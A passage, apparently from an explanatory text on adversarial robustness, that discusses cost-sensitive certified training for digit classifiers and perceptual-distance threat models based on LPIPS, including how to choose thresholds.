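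The costs can also vary with the size of the error. For an imagined forger who wants a bank to read a larger digit on a cheque, Zhang and Evans set the cost to the square of the difference between the two digits, so reading a 1 as a 9 has 64 times the cost of reading it as a 2. On MNIST with ε = 0.2, training with these costs reduced the average certified cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947. The advantage over ordinary certified training grew with ε across the budgets they tested.

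A cost table needs as much justification as a budget. It removes protection against every misclassification it marks as harmless, so using one is risky if the attacker's aims are unclear. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that there are no obvious cost tables with a real security meaning for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Perceptual distances

A more radical change is to replace the norm with a measure of how different two images look. Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS, which runs both images through a neural network and compares its internal values. If φ(x) is the list of these values after rescaling, the permitted images are those with

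‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ t

where t is a threshold. This set can include slight shifts and recolourings that lie far outside a small L-infinity ball. Adversarial training on it gave 32.5% accuracy against the five kinds of attack described earlier, compared with 0.5% for L-infinity training, although the training had used none of the five.

The set is harder to work with than a box. An attack can only approximate the projection back into it, and a proof would have to account for both the classifier and the network that measures the distance. That network's distances can also fail to match what people see. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of attack, but this is weaker evidence for images designed to exploit φ.

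The threshold t is no easier to choose than ε. Laidlaw and colleagues used their participants' answers to compare different attacks at equal visibility. Visibility is a good basis for choosing t in a system that people watch, but it would be wrong for the plate inspectors, because a faint crack is easy to overlook and still determines the label.
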